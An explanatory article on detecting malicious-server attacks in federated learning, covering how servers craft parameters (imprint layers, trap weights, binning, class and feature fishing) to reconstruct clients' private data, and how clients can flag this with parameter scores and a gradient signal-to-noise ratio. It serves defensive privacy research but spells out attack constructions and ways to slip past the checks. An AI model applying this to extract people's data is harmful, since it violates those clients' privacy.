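# How clients can detect attacks by a malicious server in federated learning

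## What a malicious server can do and what a client can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends the current model to a group of clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the result, and the server combines the results into the next version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave federated learning its name. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in the QuickType keyboard and the "Hey Siri" voice classifier.

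The raw data never leaves the client, but the client still has to trust the server, as McMahan and colleagues conceded in their introduction. A malicious server can alter the model it sends out or how it combines the clients' updates. Its operator, or an intruder who has taken it over, may want to extract private data, plant hidden behaviour in the model or ruin it. Whether a client can detect an attack depends on what the server has to change and how much of that change reaches the client.

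What a client can see also depends on the setting. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish cross-device learning, which involves up to ten billion phones and other devices, from cross-silo learning, which involves roughly 2 to 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks. A cross-device server typically picks 50 to 5,000 devices for a round, and each device will probably take part only once in training a model. An organisation in cross-silo learning can take part in every round and remember what happened in earlier ones.

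### One training round

Avent and colleagues describe a round as having five steps. The server picks clients from those available; a phone, for instance, may check in with the server only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the global model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data to produce an update. The server combines the updates and then applies the result to the global model.

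In FedSGD, the simpler of the two standard schemes, the update is a single gradient. Write $w_t$ for the parameters at round $t$, and $F_k(w)$ for the loss of client $k$, meaning the model's average error on that client's $n_k$ examples. The gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter grows. The server averages the gradients, weighting each client by its share of all $n$ examples, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

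$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A toy model has one parameter $w$, which is its guess at a number, and its loss on an example $x$ is $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$. Client A holds one example, the number 2. Client B holds three examples with a mean of 6. For this loss, a client's gradient is $w$ minus the mean of its data. If the server starts at $w_0 = 0$ with $\eta = 0.5$, A returns −2 and B returns −6. The weighted average is ¼(−2) + ¾(−6) = −5, so the new parameter is 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

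In FedAvg a client takes several steps by itself before it reports. It starts from $w_t$, repeats the local step $w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla F_k(w^k)$, usually on small batches of its data, and returns the parameters it ends with. The server averages those:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k$$

With two local steps, A moves from 0 to 1 to 1.5 and B from 0 to 3 to 4.5, and the server's average is 3.75. The best value for all four examples is their mean, 5, so FedAvg has moved closer to it with the same single exchange of messages, as it is designed to do. On real networks, McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronised gradient descent. With one local step on the full local data, the two schemes are the same.

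In the toy example, the server sent $w_0 = 0$ and received a gradient of −2 from A, so it can infer that A's only example is 2. FedAvg doesn't prevent this, because a server that knows the learning rate and the number of steps can work back just as easily from the 1.5 that A returns. The server learns only the mean of B's three numbers, which is why data reconstruction gets harder as batches grow.

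The other feature is that A and B hold different kinds of data. Researchers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". This is normal on phones because each person types different words and takes different photographs. Honest training will move the toy model towards 5, and on the way A's loss will rise from 2 to 4.5 even though nobody has attacked A. A client that treats any rise in loss on its own data as proof of tampering will therefore raise false alarms.

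### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Two standard protections limit what the server learns from updates. The first, secure aggregation, is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) hides each update with random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose A and B multiply their gradients by their numbers of examples, giving −2 and −18, and privately agree on a random number, say 7. A adds it and B subtracts it. The server receives 5 and −25, which reveal little individually, but they sum to −20, and dividing by the four examples gives the average gradient, −5. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a masked value looks completely random. It also adds a second mask and splits the secrets among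 the clients, so that the server can finish the sum when some clients drop out but cannot unmask a client that was merely slow.

The guarantee does not cover a server that tampers with the model. Bonawitz and colleagues analysed only a server that follows the protocol, one that lies about which clients have dropped out, and one that can also read the memory of a limited number of clients. On phones, the clients also have to exchange their keys through the server, which could impersonate them at that stage. The protocol's designers accepted this as a practical necessity. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) identifies a more basic problem. The security argument assumes that the server cannot influence a client's input, but in federated learning the client computes that input from parameters the server has just sent.

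Differential privacy puts a limit on how much any one client's data can change the output. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in the records of one client, and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$P(\mathcal{A}(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D')\in S) + \delta$$

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer can hardly tell whether the client took part. The procedure achieves this by adding random noise, and whether it protects against a malicious server depends on who adds the noise. In the central version, the server caps the size of each update, sums the updates and adds the noise. This protects clients from one another and from users of the finished model, but a malicious server can leave the noise out. In the local version, each client adds noise before sending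 anything, so the protection holds whatever the server does. However, the noise has to be about as large as the signal it hides, which reduces accuracy. In a distributed version, each client adds a smaller amount of noise and relies on secure aggregation to keep the server from seeing anything but the total, so this version has the weakness that Pasquini and colleagues found.

Neither protection tells a client that an attack is under way. They reduce what an attack yields.

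### The server's powers

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) uses "server" to mean anyone with root access to the machine or to its traffic. This definition is useful here because a rogue employee can do the same things as the company. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the usual distinction between two kinds of server behaviour. An honest-but-curious server sends out an unmodified model and studies the updates that come back, while a malicious one may change the model before sending it.

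Malicious servers most often attack by choosing the parameters they send to clients. These parameters change every round, so a client can't know which values to expect, and they partly determine what the client's update will contain.

The server may also choose the architecture, that is, the layers of the network and how they connect. Researchers disagree about how much this helps an attacker. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, consider an added layer easy to spot because the members of a federation agree on the architecture beforehand. Fowl and colleagues describe a different setting, in which an outside company trains its own model through someone else's federated-learning service and specifies the architecture itself, so the client has no agreed design to compare it against. Recent attacks mostly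 do not rely on changing the architecture. *No More Guessing* (2026), for example, assumes that the server cannot change it at all.

The server normally chooses the clients for each round, so it can target a particular person, as Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues point out in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021). It can also fill the round with clients of its own, which Avent and colleagues describe as a Sybil attack. If the server controls every participant except one, it can subtract the updates it knows from the total and recover the remaining client's update, despite secure aggregation. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore assumes a server that can change the global model at will and colludes with a fixed fraction of the clients.

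The server combines the updates on its own hardware, so it can drop some, alter others, or ignore them all and send back a model it made itself. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a design for verifiable aggregation, lists all of these as threats. Nothing in the basic protocol forces the server to send every client the same model, so it can also send one version to its target and another to everyone else. Pasquini and colleagues used this to bypass secure aggregation.

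A server can use these powers on only a few clients in a few rounds. Boenisch and colleagues note that this makes the attack harder to catch, and that the server still ends up with a good model because the honest rounds keep training it. A client that checks only occasionally will probably miss the rounds in which it is attacked.

### The client's view

A client has little information with which to detect these attacks. Carletti and colleagues assume that it has the architecture, the parameters it has just received, its own data, the update it computes, and a copy of the model it trained the last time it took part. Keeping that copy requires only the storage for one more set of parameters. But in cross-device learning, a phone that takes part only once has no earlier model, so a check that compares the new model with an old one suits hospitals better than phones.

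A client cannot see other clients' updates or how the server combines them. In the toy FedSGD round, suppose the server discards A's gradient and uses only B's. The new parameter is then 3 instead of 2.5. A cannot detect this unless it knows something about B, because an honest server would also have sent 3 if B's examples had averaged about 7.3, and A does not know their average. *PRoVeFL* addresses this by using several servers and assuming that at least one is honest. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) adds a bulletin board that lets clients or outside auditors verify the aggregation. Both designs change the protocol, which a single client cannot do.

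Even the list in Carletti and colleagues can overstate what a client sees, because the client's training program usually comes from the organisation that runs the server. If that program is hostile, the client sees only what the program shows it.

### What the attacker wants

Data reconstruction means recovering training examples, such as photographs or messages, from an update. Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in the client's data, and property inference means determining whether the data has some general feature. Both kinds of inference need smaller changes to the model than reconstruction does. Pasquini and colleagues describe a manipulation that can change as few as two parameters out of millions and makes their gradients non-zero only when the client's batch has the property the server is testing for.

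Poisoning makes the model worse, either in general or at a chosen task. A backdoor leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input, then makes it produce the attacker's chosen output. The literature treats both mainly as client attacks. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) attributes targeted and untargeted attacks on the model to participants and not to the server, but it also says that a hostile server can manipulate the global parameters directly and attack the aggregation. The second statement is the better guide, because a malicious server can write changes straight into the global model, while a malicious client's changes have to survive the averaging.

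| Goal | What the server does | What a client might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Data reconstruction | Sets or trains the parameters so that single examples stand out in the update; sometimes adds layers | Unfamiliar layers, oddly regular weights, a jump in loss or a change in gradient size |
| Membership or property inference | Adjusts a few parameters so that their gradients answer a yes-or-no question | A handful of gradients that are zero on almost every batch |
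| Poisoning | Drops, alters or replaces updates, or sends out a damaged model | A model that stops improving, or in which the client's own contribution has no effect |
| Backdoor | Trains or edits the global model to respond to a trigger | Very little on ordinary data |
| Reconstruction or inference by an honest-but-curious server | Keeps the updates and analyses them | Nothing |

### Detection rates and the server that only watches

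Two numbers describe how well a check works. Carletti and colleagues count by rounds: a round is positive if the client received a manipulated model and negative if it received a legitimate one. The true positive rate is the share of attack rounds that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest rounds that it flags by mistake:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

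$TP$ is the number of attack rounds that the check catches, $FN$ is the number of attack rounds it misses, $FP$ is the number of honest rounds it flags, and $TN$ is the number of honest rounds it passes.

Suppose a hospital takes part in 200 rounds and the server attacks 4 of them. The hospital's detector flags 3 of the 4 attacks and 10 of the 196 honest rounds. Its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is about 5%, but 10 of its 13 alarms are false. Attacks are presumably rare, so the false positive rate deserves at least as much attention as the true positive rate. In a cross-device round with 5,000 phones, a false positive rate of 1% means about 50 phones flag an honest model.

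Nobody can detect an honest-but-curious server from inside the protocol, because it sends exactly what an honest server would send and does its spying afterwards, on its own machines. Any check a client runs will therefore raise the alarm equally often for both servers, so its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. Carletti and colleagues call passive attacks "inherently harder to detect", which if anything understates the difficulty. The defences that help are secure aggregation, noise and larger batches, which make an update less informative.

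Fowl and colleagues observed that many attacks that supposedly assume an honest server work best on conveniently chosen models, with very wide layers or unusual activation functions, and that choosing such a model could itself be called malicious. A client might well notice a wide layer, but it could hardly tell whether the server chose it to enable an attack or as an ordinary design preference.

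For several years researchers mostly studied attacks by a server that only observes. These attacks worked well on single examples but poorly on averages over many examples. Fowl and colleagues reported that one of the best recovered 28% of the images in a batch of 48, on a generous definition of recovery. Some took this as a sign that realistic training was safe, a position that three papers made hard to defend within three months at the end of 2021. Fowl and colleagues called it "contrived" to assume an honest server when the party that wants the data runs the protocol. They calculated that a server could expect to recover more than half of a batch of 64 images exactly by adding a small module to the model. Pasquini and colleagues followed in November. In December Boenisch and colleagues recovered more than half of the images in batches of 100 by altering only the weights, because the gradient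 of a fully connected layer can contain a copy of the layer's input. Wen and colleagues added another weight-altering attack in 2022, and the malicious server has been a standard assumption since.

Work on detection came more slowly. *No More Guessing* (2026) still assumes that clients use the parameters they receive "without verification". *Hear No Evil* (2025) had already argued that skipping verification makes little sense, because a client that inspects the model on arrival can refuse to train, so that no update leaves the device.

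## Checking the parameters before training

What a client should look for in a newly arrived model depends on how private data gets into a gradient in the first place.

### How a linear layer leaks its input

In a linear (or fully connected) layer, neuron $i$ has a row of weights $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and computes $y_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ for an input $x$. The attacks below assume that the layer is followed by a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If $y_i$ is negative, the neuron is inactive, and $x$ adds nothing to the gradient of its weights and bias.

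If the neuron is active, let $\delta_i$ be its error signal, the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with $y_i$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \delta_i\, x \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i$$

The weight gradient is the input multiplied by the bias gradient, so anyone who sees both gradients can recover the input by dividing the first by the second.

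If a layer's input is (2, 3) and the error signal is 0.5, the weight gradient is (1, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input, (2, 3). If the layer is the first in the network, that input is the client's raw data.

A second example, (6, 1), that activates the same neuron with the same error signal adds (3, 0.5) to the weight gradient and 0.5 to the bias gradient. The totals are then (4, 2) and 1, so the division gives (4, 2), which is halfway between the two examples. In general, the server gets an average of every example that activated the neuron, weighted by their error signals, so a hundred photographs usually produce a blurred image.

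Sometimes only one example in a batch activates a neuron, and then even a model that the server hasn't tampered with leaks that example exactly. A malicious server tries to make this happen more often, but Boenisch and colleagues found that even a randomly initialised layer of 1,000 neurons leaked about 22% of the images in batches of 100 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A model can therefore pass every check in this section and still leak examples.

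### How handcrafted attacks separate a batch

Carletti and colleagues call an attack handcrafted if the server sets the parameters directly by rules, and learned if the server trains them to achieve its goal. Rule-based parameters tend to contain regular patterns, which the checks below look for.

Fowl and colleagues insert what they call an imprint module, a linear layer followed by a ReLU, typically at the front of the network. All its neurons have the same weights, so they measure the same property of an image, such as its average brightness. Only their biases differ, so each neuron activates above a different brightness, and these thresholds divide the range into bins equally likely to contain an image. Two neighbouring neurons respond differently only to images that fall between their thresholds. If there is just one such image, subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's leaves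 only that image's contribution.

Suppose two neurons both have the weights (½, ½), so that they measure a "brightness" of 2.5 for the example (2, 3) above and 3.5 for (6, 1). The one with bias −2 activates for both examples, so its weight gradient is (4, 2) and its bias gradient is 1, as before. The other, with bias −3, activates only for (6, 1), so its gradients are (3, 0.5) and 0.5. The weight gradients differ by (1, 1.5) and the bias gradients by 0.5, and dividing the weight difference by the bias difference gives (2, 3) again.

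The subtraction works only if the neurons have the same weights and receive the same error signals, so the server must also make their connections to the next layer uniform. *Hear No Evil* plots the parameters of an imprint layer with 128 bins in front of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. In the plot, each of the 3,072 inputs has the same weight in all 128 neurons, and the biases fall steadily after the first one.

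Image classifiers usually have their linear layers at the end, after convolutional layers have reduced the image to a shorter list of features. *Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the binning method to these existing linear layers. The server sets every weight in the first one to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. The division then recovers the features of an image, and a decoder that the server has trained on similar images turns them back into a picture. In one comparison the attack recovered about 85% of the images in batches of 256, and it works on securely aggregated updates. Shi and colleagues consider it harder to detect than an inserted layer because the architecture stays the same. A client could still notice it by checking the parameters, because the weights in the first linear layer are all identical, and in a large classifier that layer can have 4,096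 neurons and millions of weights.

Wang, Velipasalar and Gursoy (2024) arrange the neurons in pairs, as Carletti and colleagues describe. The second neuron's weights and bias are the first neuron's multiplied by a negative number, so the two are never active at the same time. Later layers have a block structure with only positive weights, which keeps the gradients easy to invert. The server also replaces the convolutional filters with pairs that add up the pixels of a small region, one with all positive weights and one with all negative. A client can look for a layer in which every second row is a multiple of the row before it.

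The trap weights of Boenisch and colleagues are much less regular. In each row, a random half of the weights are negative and the rest positive, and the server multiplies the positive ones by a factor $s$ slightly below 1. Pixel values between 0 and 1 then usually give a negative sum, so a neuron rarely activates, and when it does, it is often for a single example. Because the rows are random, different neurons isolate different examples. On ImageNet, with the same 1,000 neurons and batches of 100, trap weights raised the share of exactly recovered images from about 22% to 46%.

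Trap weights can be recognised by positive weights that are slightly smaller in magnitude than the negative ones. The best value of the scaling factor $s$ was 0.99 for ImageNet and 0.95 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, so the positive weights were only 1% or 5% smaller. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with mostly black backgrounds, it was 0.7, and a 30% difference is easier to see.

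### Matching the architecture

A client can first check whether the parameters fit the network it expects. *Hear No Evil* points out that standard software already does this. A client normally loads the server's parameters into its own copy of the network with a function such as `load_state_dict()` in PyTorch or `load_weights()` in TensorFlow. If the server has added a layer, the function either stops with an error or silently ignores the extra parameters. The attack fails in both cases, but silently ignoring the parameters also hides the attempt, so a client that wants to detect attacks should treat any mismatch as a warning.

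This check needs an independent copy of the architecture, because the parameters will always fit if the server also supplies the program that defines the network. It also doesn't help when the agreed design already begins with a linear layer, as models for tabular data often do. Fowl and colleagues note that the attacker then only has to change parameters. They add that such a layer can lie "dormant", training normally for many rounds until the server sends the crafted values, which is another reason to check every round.

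### Looking for filters that copy their input

In a convolutional network, an attacker who wants to extract raw images from a later linear layer must first get them through the convolutional layers unchanged. Boenisch and colleagues do this with filters that copy their input, using a 1 in the middle and 0 everywhere else.

Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, propose a simple test for copying. For each filter $f$ in the first convolutional layer, divide the largest entry by the sum of all the others, ignoring signs:

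$$T(f) = \frac{\max_j |f_j|}{\sum_j |f_j| - \max_j |f_j|}$$

The denominator is zero for a copying filter, so its score is infinite. A 3×3 filter with nine equal entries scores 1/8. Garov and colleagues computed the score for eight ordinary checkpoints and four networks from their own learned attack, and all twelve scored below 0.3. Twelve networks is a small sample, but a threshold could be set well above 0.3 and still catch a copying filter.

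The client has to act on the highest score in the layer, not the average, because a colour image needs only three copying filters and the attacker can fill the rest of the layer with random ones.

Adding noise to the copying filters would lower the score. But the score falls below 0.3 only when the other entries add up to more than three times the copied one, and by then the filter no longer copies much. Garov and colleagues expect such noise to make the reconstructions worse. They also argue that copying works poorly in realistic networks even without noise, because pooling and strides discard part of the image.

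The test only detects filters that copy their input, and a filter can preserve information in other ways. The paired-weight attack uses filters that add up pixels. A 3×3 filter with equal weights scores 1/8 and looks normal. Scale-MIA doesn't need copying filters because it recovers features and decodes them on the server.

### Four scores for linear layers

Carletti and colleagues compute four scores for every linear layer to catch attacks inside existing layers. A layer has $n$ neurons, $d$ inputs and a table of weights $W$.

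Neuron diversity is the average distance between the weight rows of two neurons:

$$D = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert_2$$

Weight entropy measures how varied the individual weights are. The client sorts them into $M$ intervals and finds the share $p_m$ in each:

$$H = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m \log_2 p_m$$

If all the weights are equal, $H$ is 0. If they fill eight intervals evenly, $H$ is 3.

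The rank ratio is the number of independent rows divided by the largest number possible. A row is independent if no combination of the other rows produces it.

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{rank}(W)}{\min(n, d)}$$

The bias score $B$ adds one point if the biases are in strictly rising order and another if the gaps between neighbouring biases are all nearly equal:

$$B = \mathbb{1}\left[\text{every } g_i > 0\right] + \mathbb{1}\left[\text{every } |g_i - \Delta_b| < \tau_B\right]$$

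Here $g_i$ is the gap between bias $i$ and the next one, $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, $\Delta_b$ is the regular gap and $\tau_B$ is the tolerance. The client refuses to train if any of the four scores crosses its threshold.

| Flag the model if | Conservative | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron diversity $D$ is below | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Weight entropy $H$ is below | 2 | 3 | 4 |
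| Rank ratio $R$ is below | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Bias score $B$ is at least | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The imprint layer in *Hear No Evil* has 128 neurons and 3,072 inputs. All the rows are identical, so every distance is zero and $D = 0$. Only one row is independent, so $R = 1/128$, or about 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.8. Either score is enough to reject the model. In Scale-MIA, all the weights in the layer are equal, so $H = 0$ as well.

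Paired weights are harder to detect. The two rows of a pair point in opposite directions, so they are far apart and $D$ looks normal. However, 128 neurons in 64 pairs have at most 64 independent rows, so the rank ratio $R$ is at most 0.5 if the layer has at least 128 inputs. The standard setting catches this, but a ratio of exactly 0.5 is not below the conservative threshold. With 64 inputs or fewer, $R$ can be 1, and the client has to rely on other traces.

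The scores need no private data and no earlier model, so a phone can use them in the first round and even if it takes part only once. Computing them on a data-centre GPU took about 0.16 seconds for two ResNet models and 2.1 seconds for a network with larger linear layers, though a phone would be slower. Carletti and colleagues combined the scores with two checks on the model's behaviour and detected every attack round in their tests.

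The method needs a few fixes before use. The biases in a binning attack are the negatives of rising thresholds, so they fall, but the bias score as printed detects only rising biases. A client should test both directions and allow for an exception or two, since the first bias in the *Hear No Evil* example breaks the pattern. The entropy threshold is of little use without the number of intervals $M$, which Carletti and colleagues don't give. In their procedure, the client also aborts and notifies the server, which is odd because the server is the suspected attacker.

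### Why honest training rarely looks like this

Training normally starts from random weights, so no two neurons begin alike. Under one common scheme, the weights of a layer with $d$ inputs have a variance of $2/d$. The distance between two rows is then about 2, which is 2,000 times the standard threshold for $D$. A random weight matrix also has full rank with probability one. During training, the neurons have no general tendency to become identical, because their different connections to the next layer give them different gradients. If 128 biases are independent random values, the chance that they are in rising order is one in 128 factorial, or about one in $10^{215}$.

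These arguments assume an ordinary layer, and some honest models contain layers that are not ordinary:

- Compressed models may store each weight as one of two or three values. Their entropy can't exceed 1 or 1.6, so they fail even the conservative threshold.
- Some designs deliberately give a large layer a low rank to save computation, which lowers $R$.
- Developers often set a new output layer to zero before fine-tuning. One of the two matrices in a low-rank adapter, a small add-on for fine-tuning large models, also usually starts at zero. Until training changes them, $D$, $H$ and $R$ are all 0.
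- Biases commonly start at zero too. The gaps between them are then perfectly even, which earns a point on the bias score.

The bias score is also unreliable for small layers. If $\Delta_b$ is the average gap, a classifier with two outputs has only one gap, which always equals the average, so the client would reject the model every time. Hospitals training a two-output model to say whether a scan shows a tumour, for example, could not use this check. With ten outputs, the chance that random biases are in rising order is one in 3.6 million, and the problem mostly goes away. Carletti and colleagues tested image datasets with at least ten classes, so their experiments would not have shown the problem.

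The filter test also has exceptions. A classic edge-detection filter with 8 in the middle and −1 in the eight surrounding positions scores 1, well above the 0.3 that Garov and colleagues observed. A 1×1 filter on a greyscale image has only one entry, so its score is infinite.

The members of a federation can avoid most of these false alarms by running the checks on the agreed starting model and exempting particular layers from particular scores. The exemptions should be as narrow as possible, because an exempt layer is an obvious place for an attack. For example, *Hear No Evil* describes an attack on Transformers, the networks behind most language models, in which the server disables the attention layers by setting their query weights to zero. A client should therefore check attention layers and should not accept zeros there just because it accepts them in a new output layer.

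### Attacks that the checks miss

The table compares the attacks with the checks. Carletti and colleagues tested their scores only on Scale-MIA and paired weights, so the other entries are inferred from how the attacks and checks work.

| Attack | Architecture match | Filter test | Four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted imprint layer | Catches it | Not needed | Catch it by diversity and rank |
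| Binning in existing layers | Misses it | Probably misses it | Catch it by diversity, entropy and rank |
| Paired weights | Misses it | Can miss it | Catch it mainly by rank |
| Trap weights behind copying filters | Misses it | Catches it | Diversity, entropy and rank miss it |
| Trap weights in a first linear layer | Misses it | Does not apply | Diversity, entropy and rank miss it |

The last row shows the most serious gap. If the client's data goes straight into a linear layer, the attacker needs no copying filters, and trap weights are random enough to pass checks of diversity, entropy and rank. Boenisch and colleagues discuss checking for larger negative weights, but argue that a client could never be sure that honest training had not produced them.

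That is right about certainty, but the published method for setting the weights leaves a clearer trace than the overall distribution of weights suggests. The positive weights in each row are the negative ones multiplied by $-s$ and shuffled. If the negative weights are −1 and −2 and $s$ is 0.95, the positive ones are 0.95 and 1.9. A client that sorts the positive and negative weights by absolute size will find the same ratio between every pair, which would be extremely unlikely in a model from an honest server. An attacker could avoid this by drawing the positive weights separately. It is harder to hide that the negative weights outweigh the positive ones, because this imbalance keeps the neurons inactive. In the published version every row has a negative sum, whereas in a freshly initialised layer about half the rows have a positive one. Training can shift these sums, so a client would need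 to learn what is normal for its own model before relying on them.

Attackers can also hide a regular pattern among ordinary neurons. Fowl and colleagues suggest shuffling the bins and adding random rows unrelated to the attack. Suppose a layer with at least 1,024 inputs has 128 identical rows and 896 random ones. Its rank can be as high as 897, which gives a ratio of 0.88 and passes the standard test. The average distance between rows also looks normal, because most pairs include at least one random row.

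Fowl and colleagues also describe an attack that targets a single example and needs only two bins. It recovered one image from a combined batch of 16,384. Two identical rows in a layer of a thousand would barely change any average, so a check that relies on averages could miss them.

The client can detect this kind of camouflage by comparing individual pairs of rows. It already computes all the distances to get $D$, so checking the smallest one takes almost no extra computation and would reveal even a single pair of identical rows. For paired weights, it can compare directions, since two rows that are multiples of each other point in exactly the same or opposite directions. Both comparisons need a small tolerance because a little noise can make identical rows slightly different. The same noise can also restore full rank, so the rank calculation needs a tolerance too.

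These checks don't help much against learned attacks, in which the server trains the parameters and doesn't need repeated rows or copying filters. Garov and colleagues ran their filter test on four networks manipulated by one such attack, SEER, and all four scored below 0.3, like the honest networks.

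## Checking the gradients before sending them

A client that finds nothing wrong with the parameters can still compute the gradient of each example in its batch separately and compare these gradients before sending anything. This exposes attacks in which one example supplies nearly all of the batch's gradient, so that averaging no longer hides that example.

### How one example comes to dominate a batch

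*Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) produced this effect by changing only the last layer of an image classifier. That layer gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class.

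The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that class. An example therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient when the model is confident and right, because $p$ is close to 1, and adds about as much as it can when the model is confident and wrong, because $p$ is close to 0. A server that controls which examples the model gets wrong can use this to control which examples' gradients remain in the total.

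In an attack that Wen and colleagues call class fishing, the server picks a target class and leaves that class's row of weights in the last layer unchanged. It sets all the other rows to zero and their biases to a large number, 1,000 in the experiments. The earlier layers then receive a gradient only through the target class's score. For an image of any other class, that gradient is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the target class, which is now almost zero, while an image of the target class contributes in full. The attack is crude in that it raises the loss on the target image to roughly 1,000, whereas guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a loss of about 7.

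If the batch contains several images of the target class, the server uses feature fishing to separate them. It keeps one feature $f$ of each image and sets the target class's score to $\beta(f - \theta)$ and every other score to zero. Images with a feature value well above the cutoff $\theta$ get a high score, so the model classifies them correctly with high confidence and they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The server aims to leave only one image below the cutoff.

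Suppose a two-class model receives four images of the target class with feature values 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the server sets the cutoff at 0.4. With a multiplier $\beta$ of 100, the scores are −20, 10, 20 and 50. Ignoring the sign, the first image contributes at a rate of almost exactly 1, and the next highest rate is about 0.00005.

To place the cutoff, the server needs to know how the feature varies in the client's data. It can recover the average feature value by dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient, as in the previous section. A phone may take part only once, so the server measures these averages on one group of users, fits a normal distribution and attacks a different group. If a hospital trains on the same images every round, the server can use a simpler search. It sets the cutoff at the average, measures the average of the images below the cutoff, moves the cutoff there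 and repeats. Each round removes about half of the remaining images. Wen and colleagues needed 8 rounds on average to isolate one image out of 256, and every extra round gives the client another chance to notice the attack. *ARES* (2026), which presents a newer single-round attack, also lists fishing as needing more than one round in its comparison of attacks.

The search finds the image with the lowest feature value first and takes far longer to reach a typical image. Wen and colleagues point out that the outliers may belong to underrepresented groups, so those groups may face a higher risk.

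The published attack would also fail the parameter checks in the previous section. Only one row of the last layer is non-zero, so in a ResNet-18 with 512 features and 1,000 classes, that layer would have a rank ratio of 1/512. But a federation that exempts a newly zeroed output layer from those checks would let the attack through, and an attacker might find less conspicuous weights with the same effect. The gradients reveal the attack whichever weights the server chose, because the attack only works if one example dominates them.

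### The disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio

Garov and colleagues turned this observation into a score, the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio or D-SNR. Write $g_{i,\ell}$ for the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to the weights of layer $\ell$. Then

$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{\ell}\; \frac{\max_i \lVert g_{i,\ell} \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert g_{i,\ell} \rVert - \max_i \lVert g_{i,\ell} \rVert}$$

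The double bars denote the length of a gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The numerator is the length of the longest gradient in the batch, which is the signal the server is trying to recover. The denominator is the sum of the lengths of all the others, which act as noise. The client computes this ratio for every fully connected and convolutional layer (98% of the weights in ResNet-18) and keeps the highest result, because an attack needs only one layer that isolates an example.

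If four examples have gradients of length 1, 1, 1 and 1 in some layer, the score is 1/(4 − 1), or 0.33. If the lengths are 9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 9/0.3, or 30. A score $s$ means that the largest gradient accounts for a share $s/(1+s)$ of the total length, which is 25% in the first case and 97% in the second. The lowest possible score for a batch of $B$ examples is $1/(B-1)$. A batch of one always scores infinity, which is right because its gradient isn't mixed with any others.

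Like the parameter checks, D-SNR needs no earlier model, but the client has to compute a separate gradient for each example, which ordinary training avoids. A FedAvg client would also have to repeat the check at each local step, because D-SNR is defined for one gradient at a time.

A malicious server can lower the score by weakening the attack. The table shows what happens in the four-image example above as the server reduces the multiplier, assuming that the gradients differ only because of the error rates.

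| Multiplier $\beta$ | Contributions of the four images | D-SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 0.00005, about 0, about 0 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | 0.98, 0.12, 0.02, 0.00005 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.73, 0.38, 0.27, 0.08 | 1.0 |

With a multiplier of 5 the score looks harmless, but half of what the server receives now comes from the other three images.

### Does a low score mean a failed attack?

Garov and colleagues tested this trade-off on CIFAR-10. As a baseline, they computed the score for eight checkpoints from ordinary training on 30 batches of 16, 32 or 64 images. They then ran the fishing attack on batches containing only cars. The original attack always gives an infinite score, so they varied the multiplier to weaken it. Whenever they could reconstruct an image, the score was unusually high. When they weakened the attack enough to bring the score into the range of most ordinary networks, the reconstruction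 failed.

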